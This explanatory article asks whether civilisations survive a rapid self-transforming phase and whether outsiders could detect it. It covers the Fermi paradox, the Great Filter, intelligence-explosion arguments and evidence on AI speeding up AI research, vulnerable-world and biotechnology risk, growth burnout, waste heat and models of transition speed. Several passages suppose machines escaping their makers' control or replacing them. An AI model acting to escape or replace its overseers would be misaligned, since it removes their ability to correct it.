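# Do advanced civilisations survive rapid self-transformation, and could outsiders detect it?

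## What is a rapid self-transforming phase, and what has the silent sky to do with it?

A rapid self-transforming phase is a period, short compared with a civilisation's history, when it changes its own intelligence, technology or energy use faster than its institutions can adapt. Writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and on the long-run risks of technology have described such a phase under various names. They ask whether civilisations usually survive it and whether observers around another star could tell. The second question matters because nobody has found signs of any other civilisation, and the phase might explain this if it usually destroys them.

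The change has to come from the civilisation itself, so an asteroid strike doesn't count, however fast it remakes a society. The definition sets no number of years because speed is relative to how quickly a society can adapt. A century of upheaval may be manageable for a society that rewrites its laws every decade but ruinous for one that needs three hundred years to do it. The definition also allows for different outcomes. The civilisation could collapse, reach a calm maturity, or be replaced by something it built.

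### Versions of the idea

The mildest version comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1978 article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which says that humanity is now passing through a "technological adolescence". The dangers he listed were nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, growing populations, shortages of food and resources, and environmental damage, but not thinking machines. The metaphor also implies that a civilisation normally survives this phase and remains the same civilisation, as an adolescent normally becomes an adult and is still the same person.

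The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had already described a much sharper change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine (later writers say "superintelligence") as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not see it mainly as a threat. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

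Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that passage and drew the conclusion he thought Good had avoided, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, used "singularity" for the point past which human models of the future stop working. He argued that natural selection solves problems by trying out solutions on living animals, while humans try them out in their heads, thousands of times faster. In his view, anything that could run such trials faster still would outpace humans as humans outpaced other animals. He allowed several routes to that point, including large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain, so his version doesn't strictly need artificial intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it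 happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway.

That last possibility exposes the gap in the 1965 argument. A machine may be able to design a better machine and still find each improvement harder than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that one can check, at least in principle. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level, and let $\dot A$ be the pace at which researchers (human or machine) improve it. Now raise $A$ by 1%, hold human labour and computing power fixed, and ask by what percentage $\dot A$ rises. The answer has two parts:

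$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the ease of making new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make AI more capable ($C$) and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the sum is below 1, growth slows as $A$ rises and the process fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Above 1, every gain speeds up the next, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but most writers use it for any such feedback loop that makes capability rise very fast. The terms can also change, so a process that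 starts above 1 can stall once it runs short of data, computing power or human judgement.

A stalled explosion could still be a rapid self-transforming phase. Such a phase requires change faster than institutions can adapt, and a growth spurt of a few years might be fast enough.

### How far Earth has got

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic says its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents, working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Both companies were measuring themselves. The best outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that spent eleven weeks with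 Anthropic's internal data. The passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, on METR's uncertain estimate, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal of this on trust.

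None of this shows that the loop would sustain itself. In September Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, for the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports, they put the actual gain at 9% since coding agents came out, and rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope number, and the newer findings may push it up. The two results are compatible because the 15% threshold assumes that inputs such as computing power stay constant. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic used more and more computing power throughout the period, even if that growth did not cause the speed-up. The two teams also overlap, since Tom Cunningham works at METR. The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. METR found no convincing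 sign of a major one over the next year, but Anthropic's own study, as described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. So Earth has a working feedback loop in one industry, and it still relies on people. None of these figures measures whether institutions are already failing to keep up.

### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

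If other civilisations exist, many of them should have gone through the phase long ago, since many planetary systems are far older than ours. Their fates would provide the only statistics on how the phase tends to end.

There seem to be no cases to count. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about this over lunch in 1950, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) took the title of *Where Are They?* from his question. Our galaxy has something like 100 billion stars and the observable universe something like 100 billion galaxies, yet nobody has seen an alien visitor, signal or artefact. This tension is called the Fermi paradox. Distance alone doesn't resolve it. On Bostrom's figures, a self-copying probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could lead to the settlement of every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and one ten times slower would need perhaps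 twenty million. Evolution took billions of years to produce anyone who could build such a probe, so either delay is small by comparison.

Astronomers usually do their counting with an equation named after Frank Drake, who ran the first serious radio search. It multiplies the supply of suitable stars by the chances that planets, life, intelligence and technology appear, and then by the lifetime of a technical civilisation. Everything before the lifetime amounts to a birth rate, so the equation has a short form:

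$$N = R \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilisations detectable now, $R$ is the number of new ones per year, and $L$ is the average number of years each stays detectable. If one new civilisation appears in the galaxy each year and each stays detectable for a million years, there are a million of them at any moment, which is the number Sagan and his colleagues favoured. If each stays detectable for only a hundred years, there are a hundred, scattered among some 250 billion stars, and a radio astronomer could search for a very long time without finding one.

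So a deadly phase soon after the invention of radio would be enough to leave no signals to detect, even in a galaxy full of life. Sagan thought that if a thorough search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can set up powerful transmitters. But $L$ measures how long a civilisation can be detected, which may differ from how long it survives. A civilisation that switches off its transmitters after a century and survives for another million years contributes as much to $N$ as one that destroys itself after a century.

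### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, started from a different kind of absence. Signals can be missed, or never sent. What struck him was that nothing out there looks *rebuilt*. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and he expected at least some descendants of any surviving, internally competitive society to do the same in space, using whatever matter and energy they found and visibly altering the places they settled. But astronomers explain the planets, stars and galaxies they see very well by dead physical processes. From this he drew what he called his one data point: among the billion trillion stars in our past universe, none has produced a civilisation that went on to a lasting expansion at close to the speed of light. (Strictly, none that started early enough for us to know about it by now.)

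Something must therefore make it extremely improbable that dead matter leads to a lasting, expanding civilisation, and Hanson named it the Great Filter. He divided the path into nine steps, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. the right star system, with organic material
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
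6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where humanity is now
9. a colonisation explosion

At least one of these steps must be far harder than it looks. If the hard part comes before our own stage (an early filter), the sky is empty because hardly anyone gets as far as the phase. If it comes between the eighth and ninth steps (a late filter), plenty of civilisations may have got as far as we have, but almost none went on to do anything visible on a large scale. The phase falls between those two steps, which is why it comes up in this literature. Hanson suspected the biological steps because we understand them least.

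### How universal a late filter must be

Even a very deadly late filter would explain only part of the silence. Hanson also made a finer count, with the right kind of planet at the start, about nine hard biological steps, and the avoidance of self-destruction at the end. These eleven steps could explain the silence if each let through, on average, one case in a hundred. Only one case in $10^{22}$ would then pass them all, and there are roughly $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe. If the rapid self-transforming phase destroys ninety-nine civilisations in every hundred, it supplies only two of those twenty-two factors of ten. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological ruin. Even then, other steps would have to account for the remaining sixteen factors.

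The same point can be put as a formula. Say that $n$ civilisations have entered the phase at places and times from which we would notice the result, and that a share $v$ of such phases leads to something visible. If the cases are independent, the chance that we see nothing is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-v)^n \approx e^{-vn}$$

With a million civilisations and $v$ at 1%, we would expect ten thousand visible cases, and the chance of seeing none is effectively zero. Silence stops being surprising only when $v$ falls to about one in a million. A late step therefore explains the silence only if it stops nearly every civilisation, because a few exceptions could fill the sky with signs. This universality requirement loosens if $n$ is small. With ten civilisations and $v$ at 10%, there is about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing, but then whatever kept $n$ down to ten explains most of the silence.

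Bostrom rules out independent accidents, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, as filters because they may destroy many civilisations but some will be lucky. Ordinary collapses are also poor filters, because they only delay a civilisation's expansion. A society could have fallen and recovered a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. He thinks the best candidate is a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover, and whose discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

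The discovery condition is fairly easy to accept, because physics is the same everywhere. Sagan similarly assumed that any technical civilisation in the galaxy would discover radio. The disaster condition is much stronger, because it has to hold for civilisations that were cautious, warned or merely slow, as well as for reckless ones. Bostrom says only that it is "not farfetched" to suppose that such a technology exists, which seems about right, since nobody has yet given an example.

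Explanations in which everybody survives have the same difficulty, because they too must hold for nearly every civilisation. Several astronomers have proposed that lasting civilisations give up aggression and material growth, and so never spread. Hanson replied that situations like ours would have to lead to this outcome with "a very high reliability", and that they had offered no reason to expect it. If even one peaceful society in a thousand later began to spread, the silence would still need an explanation.

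### Four ways the phase can end

The quantity $v$ describes what an outsider could see, regardless of who is responsible for it. Hanson's colonists may be machine intelligences, either artificial or copied from living minds, and Bostrom expects AI to steer the probes. If machines outlive the species that built them and then spread across the galaxy, something has passed through the Great Filter, even though that species is dead. So it helps to separate the fate of the makers (the species that entered the phase) from what can be seen afterwards.

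| | Something visible follows | Nothing visible follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The makers survive** | They settle other systems, build on a large scale or transmit | They live on without leaving signs that outsiders can detect |
| **The makers perish** | A successor they built spreads, builds or transmits | War, ecological collapse or a runaway technology ends them, and nothing carries on |

A silent sky is evidence against both outcomes in the visible column. The strength of that evidence depends on how many civilisations entered the phase and how well astronomers have searched. With those two factors fixed, the chance of silence depends only on $v$. The two outcomes in the other column look the same from a distance, so someone who thought quiet survival three times as likely as silent ruin before considering the silence should still think so afterwards.

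Silence can still change someone's estimate of survival. Suppose that civilisations commonly reach the phase and that silence completely rules out the visible column. One person starts by giving 40% to visible survivors, 20% to visible successors, 10% to quiet survivors and 30% to silent ruin. Her estimate of survival drops from 50% to 25%. Another starts with 10%, 50%, 20% and 20% in the same order, and his estimate rises from 30% to 50%. They have the same evidence, and their estimates move in opposite directions only because they began with different beliefs about whether survivors or successors are noisier. If hardly any civilisations reach the phase because the filter is early, the silence gives neither person a reason to change their estimate.

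A signal would be ambiguous in a similar way, because the sender could be a civilisation that survived its technological adolescence or the machines that replaced it. Sagan hoped that a single message from space would prove that a civilisation can live through this period, but it would prove only that the sender, whichever it was, had survived. Transmitters run by either could look exactly alike from three hundred light-years away, and only the contents of the message, if anyone managed to decode it, might tell them apart.

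## Why might such a phase destroy a civilisation?

A civilisation could lose control of the machines it builds. Writers have also described three other ways the phase could destroy it, in enough detail to support calculations. The power to destroy may spread to too many people, growth may require new inventions faster than anyone can produce them, or energy use alone may overheat the planet. Any of these could be fatal on Earth without meeting the universality requirement.

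### Destructive power in many hands

In 2008 Bostrom only suggested that some technology might ruin nearly everyone who discovers it, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he described how that could happen. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

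An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make without the resources of a state. In his best-known example, he imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about eight thousand people on Earth would want to and be able to.

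Bostrom thinks the world as it stands could not cope with this, because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law or cooperate on global problems, and among billions of people some will always want to do terrible things. He calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves that condition. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

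Even if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it doesn't amount to a Great Filter. By "devastation" Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. A civilisation could recover from that within a few centuries. The hypothesis also exempts any civilisation with thorough enough policing and a strong enough world government. Many people on Earth would hate both, but a species that cared less about privacy, or had no rival states, might always have had them.

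In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) gives a formula for the danger of many people having access to a destructive technology. He argues that every technical species will inevitably discover biotechnology. Anything that evolved must pass on instructions for building the next generation, the process sometimes goes wrong, and a species that wants to live will learn to correct the errors. The ability to cure genetic diseases also makes it possible to cause them. This is a decent argument that biotechnology meets Bostrom's discovery condition.

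Now suppose that $E$ actors each have the means to end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance $P$ of using it in any year, whether from malice, madness or a laboratory accident. Civilisation gets through a year only if none of them does. The chance that it lasts $t$ years is therefore

$$S(t) = (1-P)^{Et} \approx e^{-EPt}$$

The product $EP$ is the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that a surviving civilisation ends. The average lifetime is $1/EP$ and the median is about $0.7/EP$.

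A risk too small for most people to notice in their lifetimes can destroy nearly all civilisations if it lasts. Sotos's main example has a million actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance ($P$) per year of destroying their civilisation, so the hazard is about one in a thousand per year. At that rate, half of the remaining civilisations are destroyed about every 700 years. After 80 halvings, or about 56,000 years, roughly one in $10^{24}$ is left. Sotos gives $10^{24}$ as the number of stars in the visible universe, so if every star had started with one civilisation, about one would survive.

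The million is a guess about the future, though not an absurd one. Sotos searched a database of medical research and found more than 1.5 million names on articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 of them on at least five articles. He then imagined 200,000 hospitals employing perhaps a million people to write custom viruses that treat cancer. The value of $P$ has no such basis, because nobody has measured anything like it, though Sotos calls one in a billion optimistic.

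The main difficulty is the 56,000 years. After the first thousand years, 37% of these civilisations survive. In a galaxy with a million civilisations, silence would require survival to fall to about one in a million, which takes nearly 14,000 years. Sotos reasonably expects biotechnology to come before interstellar travel because it is much easier, but it would have to come many thousands of years earlier to act as a filter.

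Once a civilisation has settled several planets, Sotos treats each as a separate civilisation with its own $E$ and $P$. Whether the lineage survives then depends on how quickly its planets found new settlements compared with how quickly they die out. Suppose each planet has a one in a thousand chance of dying out each year and founds a new settlement every five hundred years on average. By a standard result for birth and death processes, a lineage that begins on one planet eventually dies out with a probability equal to the death rate divided by the birth rate, which here is one half. Otherwise, it keeps growing. Sotos answers that fast colonisers would have filled the galaxy by now, and that we don't see a full galaxy. But he can't use the empty galaxy as a premise, because that is what he is trying to explain with his model.

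The formula also gives every civilisation the same hazard. If one in a thousand were unusually careful, with a hazard of one in a million per year, nearly all of the careful ones would still exist after 56,000 years. About one civilisation in a thousand would then survive, rather than one in $10^{24}$. Sotos writes that letting $P$ vary around its average would lower the odds of survival. That is right for variation among the actors within a civilisation, where one fanatic is enough to destroy it, but variation between civilisations raises the share that survive, because the safer ones last longer.

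Sotos acknowledges that $E$ and $P$ would not stay constant either. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median life of a civilisation would fall from 700 years to about 135, by his formula for a growing $E$. Defences would reduce the hazard, and if they halved it every century, about 87% of civilisations would never be destroyed this way.

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defence would win. Attacks may come in series, each needing its own remedy, so a million possible attacks that each took a year to remedy would leave a civilisation exposed for a million years. Defenders have to detect the germ, develop a cure, make perhaps billions of doses and hand them out before the infection takes hold, and leaders have to decide in time to act. Some attacks may have no possible defence. These are good reasons to expect a dangerous period, but the first assumes that each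 defence works against only one attack. Clean indoor air and good masks would help against many airborne germs, including unknown ones. Attackers would have to stay ahead for more than ten thousand years on nearly every inhabited planet to make a filter. Every attack would also have to succeed completely, because the model doesn't count near misses.

### Growth that outruns innovation

Sotos's catastrophe needs somebody to cause it. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, describe one that could follow from success alone. They begin with cities. When a city doubles in size, its wages, patents and crime more than double, apparently because each resident has more contacts with other people. Such quantities grow as $N^b$, where $N$ is the population and $b$ is about 1.2 for some of them. Bettencourt and colleagues had built this into an equation for the growth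 of a city. Without the term for the cost of keeping existing residents alive, it reads

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^b$$

where $a$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $N^b$ and integrating from a starting population $N_0$ gives

$$N(t) = \left[N_0^{-(b-1)} - a(b-1)\,t\right]^{-1/(b-1)}$$

If $b$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at a definite time,

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a(b-1)N_0^{\,b-1}}$$

and $N$ becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth ($b=1$) never does this, since its doubling time stays the same. With $b$ at 1.2, each doubling takes only 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a century, infinitely many doublings fit into about 770 years.

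No real population becomes infinite, so growth must stop before $t^*$. Either the society runs out of resources and collapses, or an innovation changes the constants and starts a new curve. But the new curve begins with a larger $N_0$, so its own deadline arrives sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city that obeys the same law. Eventually the deadlines would come faster than the society can innovate, or at least so fast that a war or a drought could make it miss one. They call this "asymptotic burnout".

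How quickly the squeeze tightens depends on $b$. At 1.2, with the other constants unchanged, the population has to grow 32-fold before the time to the next deadline halves. That is a gentle sort of squeeze. Wong and Bartlett think that exchanges between artificial agents might push $b$ above 2, at which point even a society that met every deadline would have only a finite time left. (The threshold of 2 fits a population that rises by about the same amount in each cycle. If it doubles in each cycle, the total time is finite for any $b$ above 1.)

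Wong and Bartlett's alternative to burnout is "homeostatic awakening", a deliberate turn from growth to stability. A society has to understand where it is heading and find out how to change course before burnout arrives. They cite as precedents the bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction of the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the whaling moratorium of 1982. In each case people restrained one harmful activity, but Wong and Bartlett admit that humanity has yet to discover how to give up growth in general.

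They answer the universality requirement by arguing that it doesn't matter what share of civilisations give up growth in time, because those that do and those that collapse both stop expanding. The argument works only if hardly any civilisation keeps expanding without collapsing. If it holds, it would also supply a mechanism for *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009), which proposed that we see no other civilisations because exponential growth can't last.

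Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, point out that critics need to show only that a non-negligible share of civilisations keep growing, not that continued growth is likely. They doubt that a law about cities applies to whole civilisations, which can do things that cities can't, such as regulating an economy or learning from another country's crisis. They concede, however, that governments often ignore research, including climate research. They also deny that history contains an example of burnout. Wong and Bartlett mention Babylon, Angkor and Chichen Itza, but those collapses were local, and successor societies took over much of what was left.

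Studies of cities partly support the doubt about scale. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that in Sweden, wealth rises more steeply with population as a single city grows over time than it does between smaller and larger cities. The scaling over time was still superlinear, so this doesn't refute Wong and Bartlett, but an exponent taken from a comparison of cities may be the wrong one for an equation that describes growth over time. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* reports that household use of electricity and water rises only in proportion to population, so runaway growth doesn't apply to all of a city's demands. The growth rate of the human population has also been falling since the 1960s, whereas the equation implies that it should rise as $N$ does. Wong and Bartlett list the step from cities to civilisations among their assumptions and say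 there is no evidence for the hypothesis yet, beyond its roots in the general laws of living systems.

### The heat limit

Physics alone suggests that waste heat limits how much energy a civilisation can use on one planet. Energy from fuel or nuclear reactions ends up almost entirely as heat, and the planet must warm until it radiates that extra heat to space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how this warming would affect a species whose energy use keeps growing exponentially on one planet. The warming is separate from the greenhouse effect, so switching from coal to fusion would not prevent it.

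At present it is tiny. Humans used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which comes to 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe (a quarter of that), and without the 30% that the Earth reflects, the planet absorbs about 238. That is some 5,900 times the human figure. At 1% growth a year, human energy use would draw level with the absorbed sunlight after

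$$t = \frac{\ln 5900}{\ln 1.01} \approx 870 \text{ years}$$

The planet would be in serious trouble well before then. In Balbi and Lingam's simple energy balance, surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the total heat. Starting from energy use in 2022 and an average temperature of 15°C, their formula gives these dates:

| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
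|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible global collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 630 | 310 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans | 42 | 700 | 350 |
| 42°C | The planet may lose much of its water | 172 | 840 | 420 |
| 54°C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 238 | 870 | 440 |

If engineers cut waste heat tenfold, they would delay every date in the 1% column by only about 230 years. Solar power adds less heat than reactors do, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but even perfect panels covering the planet couldn't supply more energy than it receives from the sun. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would match the sunlight the planet absorbs in about 90 years, so a phase of fast enough growth could reach the heat limit within a lifetime.

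Waste heat is close to a universal limit on growth, because thermodynamics is the same everywhere. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by at least 1% a year could not continue for 1,000 years around any type of star they considered. But waste heat is a much weaker explanation for extinction. They list two ways to avoid that outcome: a civilisation could stop increasing its energy use or move its energy-hungry activities into space. It might also shade its planet. The warming would be measurable and would build up over decades or centuries, so a species would have to see the danger coming and carry on regardless. Nearly all species might do that, but nothing in the physics implies that they would. Moving into space also doesn't explain well why we have detected no one, since large structures off the planet may be among the easiest things to detect.

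### Collapse and extinction

None of these three mechanisms has to kill a species. Balbi and Lingam note that growth might bring down a technological society without wiping it out, and that using less energy afterwards could help it last longer. Wong and Bartlett expect some lineages to survive burnout and perhaps build cities again. Sotos counts a civilisation as dead once it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, so a civilisation of a billion farmers could count as dead.

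*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates how a society might collapse repeatedly. Each of ten imagined futures for Earth was run 200 times over 1,000 simulated years, with small random changes to most of the inputs. In each run, technology grows and resources shrink by fixed amounts every year. The society collapses when its resources run out, or earlier if a random catastrophe strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

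In the Living with the Land scenario, a society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy it recovers a tenth of the original stock, uses that up in 24 years, and collapses again. Its duty cycle, the fraction of the thousand years in which it is active, is about 38%, the lowest of the ten scenarios.

Seven of the scenarios collapsed in every run. An authoritarian scenario called Big Brother Is Watching collapsed nearly ten times per run on average, and restarted each time. In the Transhumanism scenario, about two-thirds of the runs had no collapse. Its hazard was one in 2,000 per year, which gives a 61% chance of getting through a thousand years under the constant-hazard formula. The other two scenarios could not collapse, because Blanco and colleagues had set their resource depletion and hazard to zero.

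Seven out of ten is not an estimate of Earth's chance of collapse, because Blanco and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They also say that their values for the depth of collapse and the speed of recovery don't come from observation. Their model assumes that technology grows linearly, with no sudden breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence, and that nobody settles space. They warn that scenarios based on Earth may not apply to other civilisations. RBC-Ukraine reported that the study is a preprint that has not yet gone through full peer review. Its most useful result may be the comparison of remedies. In most of the scenarios that collapsed, the rate of resource use and the share of resources recovered afterwards made more difference than the hazard rate.

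The model can't show how often collapse leads to extinction, because its equations restore some resources after every collapse. It also counts a society as active whenever any resources remain, however little technology the society has. In Living with the Land, each collapse destroys four-fifths of the technology and the short recoveries regain little, so by the later cycles technology never returns to even a fifth of its starting level. The society still counts as active for 24 years at a time, though it might have nothing visible from another star.

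Blanco and colleagues suggest that intermittent civilisations help to explain the silence, but the effect is small by their own numbers. They calculate how long a civilisation is detectable by multiplying its span by its duty cycle, the fraction of that span when it is active. With a duty cycle of 38%, 380,000 out of a million civilisations would still be detectable at any moment.

Repeated collapses could act as a filter if each carried some risk of ending the civilisation for good. If that risk were 10%, about 35% of civilisations would survive ten collapses, and about one in 38,000 would survive a hundred. At the pace of Big Brother Is Watching, a hundred collapses would take about ten thousand years, and a civilisation would have to go all that time without becoming stable or settling another world. Nobody knows the true risk per collapse. Earth's history is little help, because every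 past collapse left people elsewhere who carried on, and the collapse of a global civilisation would not.

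## Does a faster transition raise or lower the danger?

Speed can do either, depending on the kind of danger. Bostrom drew the relevant distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. A nuclear standoff is an example, since every extra year brings another chance of war. Step risk comes with one particular change, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and is over once the change is complete. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls it "transition risk", as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).)

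A civilisation that gets through the phase in half the time faces about half the state risk, but its step risk may not fall at all. Bostrom compared step risk to a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Step risk may even rise, because people in a hurry test less and catch fewer mistakes.

### How much step risk is speed worth?

Some invented numbers show how the two trade off. Say that the phase lasts 100 years, with a state risk of 0.1% a year and a single step risk of 5%. The chance of getting through is

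$$0.999^{100} \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$$

If the phase takes ten years instead, the total state risk becomes very small, and the civilisation does better as long as its step risk stays below about 13%, more than double the step risk of the slower transition. But if the annual state risk is 0.01%, that limit drops to just under 6%, and moving faster barely helps. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on the state risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

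The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to take a dangerous step. Let $h$ be the yearly state risk and $q(t)$ the step risk if the civilisation waits $t$ years, which falls as safety work goes on. The chance of surviving both is $e^{-ht}(1-q(t))$, and it peaks when

$$\frac{-q'(t)}{1-q(t)} = h$$

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of work raises the chance of surviving the transition by a larger proportion than the year's wait lowers the chance of reaching it. Bostrom (2026) credits this rule to Binder in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Suppose the step risk, the danger of the transition itself, starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. If the state risk, the danger of remaining in the current state, is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 30 years, by which time the step risk is down to 1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the best wait is about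 8 years, and the civilisation has to accept a step risk of 9%.

### What it takes to last

Getting through the phase isn't enough if the danger continues afterwards. When the hazard rate $h$ changes over time, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right)$$

which reduces to Sotos's constant-hazard formula when $h$ never changes. A civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever only if the hazard rate, summed over all future time, is finite. At a constant 1% a century, the sum grows without limit. About 37% of civilisations are still alive after 10,000 years, and practically none after the two million years or so that Bostrom allowed for settling the galaxy. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total comes to only 2%, and about 98% survive for ever.

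A falling hazard isn't always sufficient. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. That sum is infinite too, so every civilisation dies eventually. But it grows so slowly that about 90% would still be alive after two million years, which is long enough to produce many detectable signs. The condition is therefore stricter than the Fermi paradox requires. It matters more for the choice between speed and caution, because it rules out stopping permanently. A civilisation that freezes its technology at a level with any state risk will eventually be destroyed.

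### Moving through the dangerous levels faster

Economic models before *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) mostly treated stagnation as perfectly safe, so growth could only add danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if a risky technology already exists, growth can also remove danger by bringing forward technical remedies or the wealth to pay for them.

The simplest part of the argument needs only a change of variable. Let the yearly hazard depend on the level of technology $A$, and let $v$ be the speed at which technology advances through that level. Then

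$$\int h\,dt = \int \frac{h(A)}{v}\,dA$$

If a civilisation moves through every level twice as fast, the total danger halves, because it spends half as long at each one. It may well be in more danger next year than it would have been at the slower speed, because it will have reached a more dangerous level by then, but it is still safer over the whole transition.

The other part of the argument concerns what people choose to do with their money. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (the first version, from 2020, which he wrote alone), assumed that the hazard rises with total consumption $C$ and falls with total spending on safety $H$, roughly as

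$$h \propto \frac{C^{\varepsilon}}{H^{\beta}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\beta$ and $C$ and $H$ grow in step, the world becomes more dangerous as it grows. But richer people get less out of each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible planner moves resources from $C$ to $H$. The hazard then rises, peaks and declines, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the early years riskier but brings the decline forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that this is appealing because it means fewer years of risk in total, even if each of them is worse. Aschenbrenner also found that if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

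So far the model contains only state risk. The 2025 paper adds step risk by letting experiments themselves be dangerous, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the danger is simply proportional to the rate of experimenting, speed makes no difference to it, since the same experiments happen earlier. If it rises more than proportionally, speed makes it worse. Say it rises with the square of the speed, as $kv^2$ a year. Each unit of technological progress then carries a total danger of

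$$\frac{h}{v} + kv$$

which is smallest at $v = \sqrt{h/k}$. That is above zero whenever there is any state risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner get the same result more generally. They add that the safest growth rate "may easily be high".

The safest speed may also be low. In the squared version, a state risk a hundred times smaller makes the safest speed ten times slower. So the result is a reason not to stop for ever, but it gives no reason to think that a civilisation already moving quickly should maintain its speed. A civilisation moving faster than the safest speed should slow down, so 2PM, a business newsletter, was wrong to conclude from the result that caution should guide the direction of change but never slow it.

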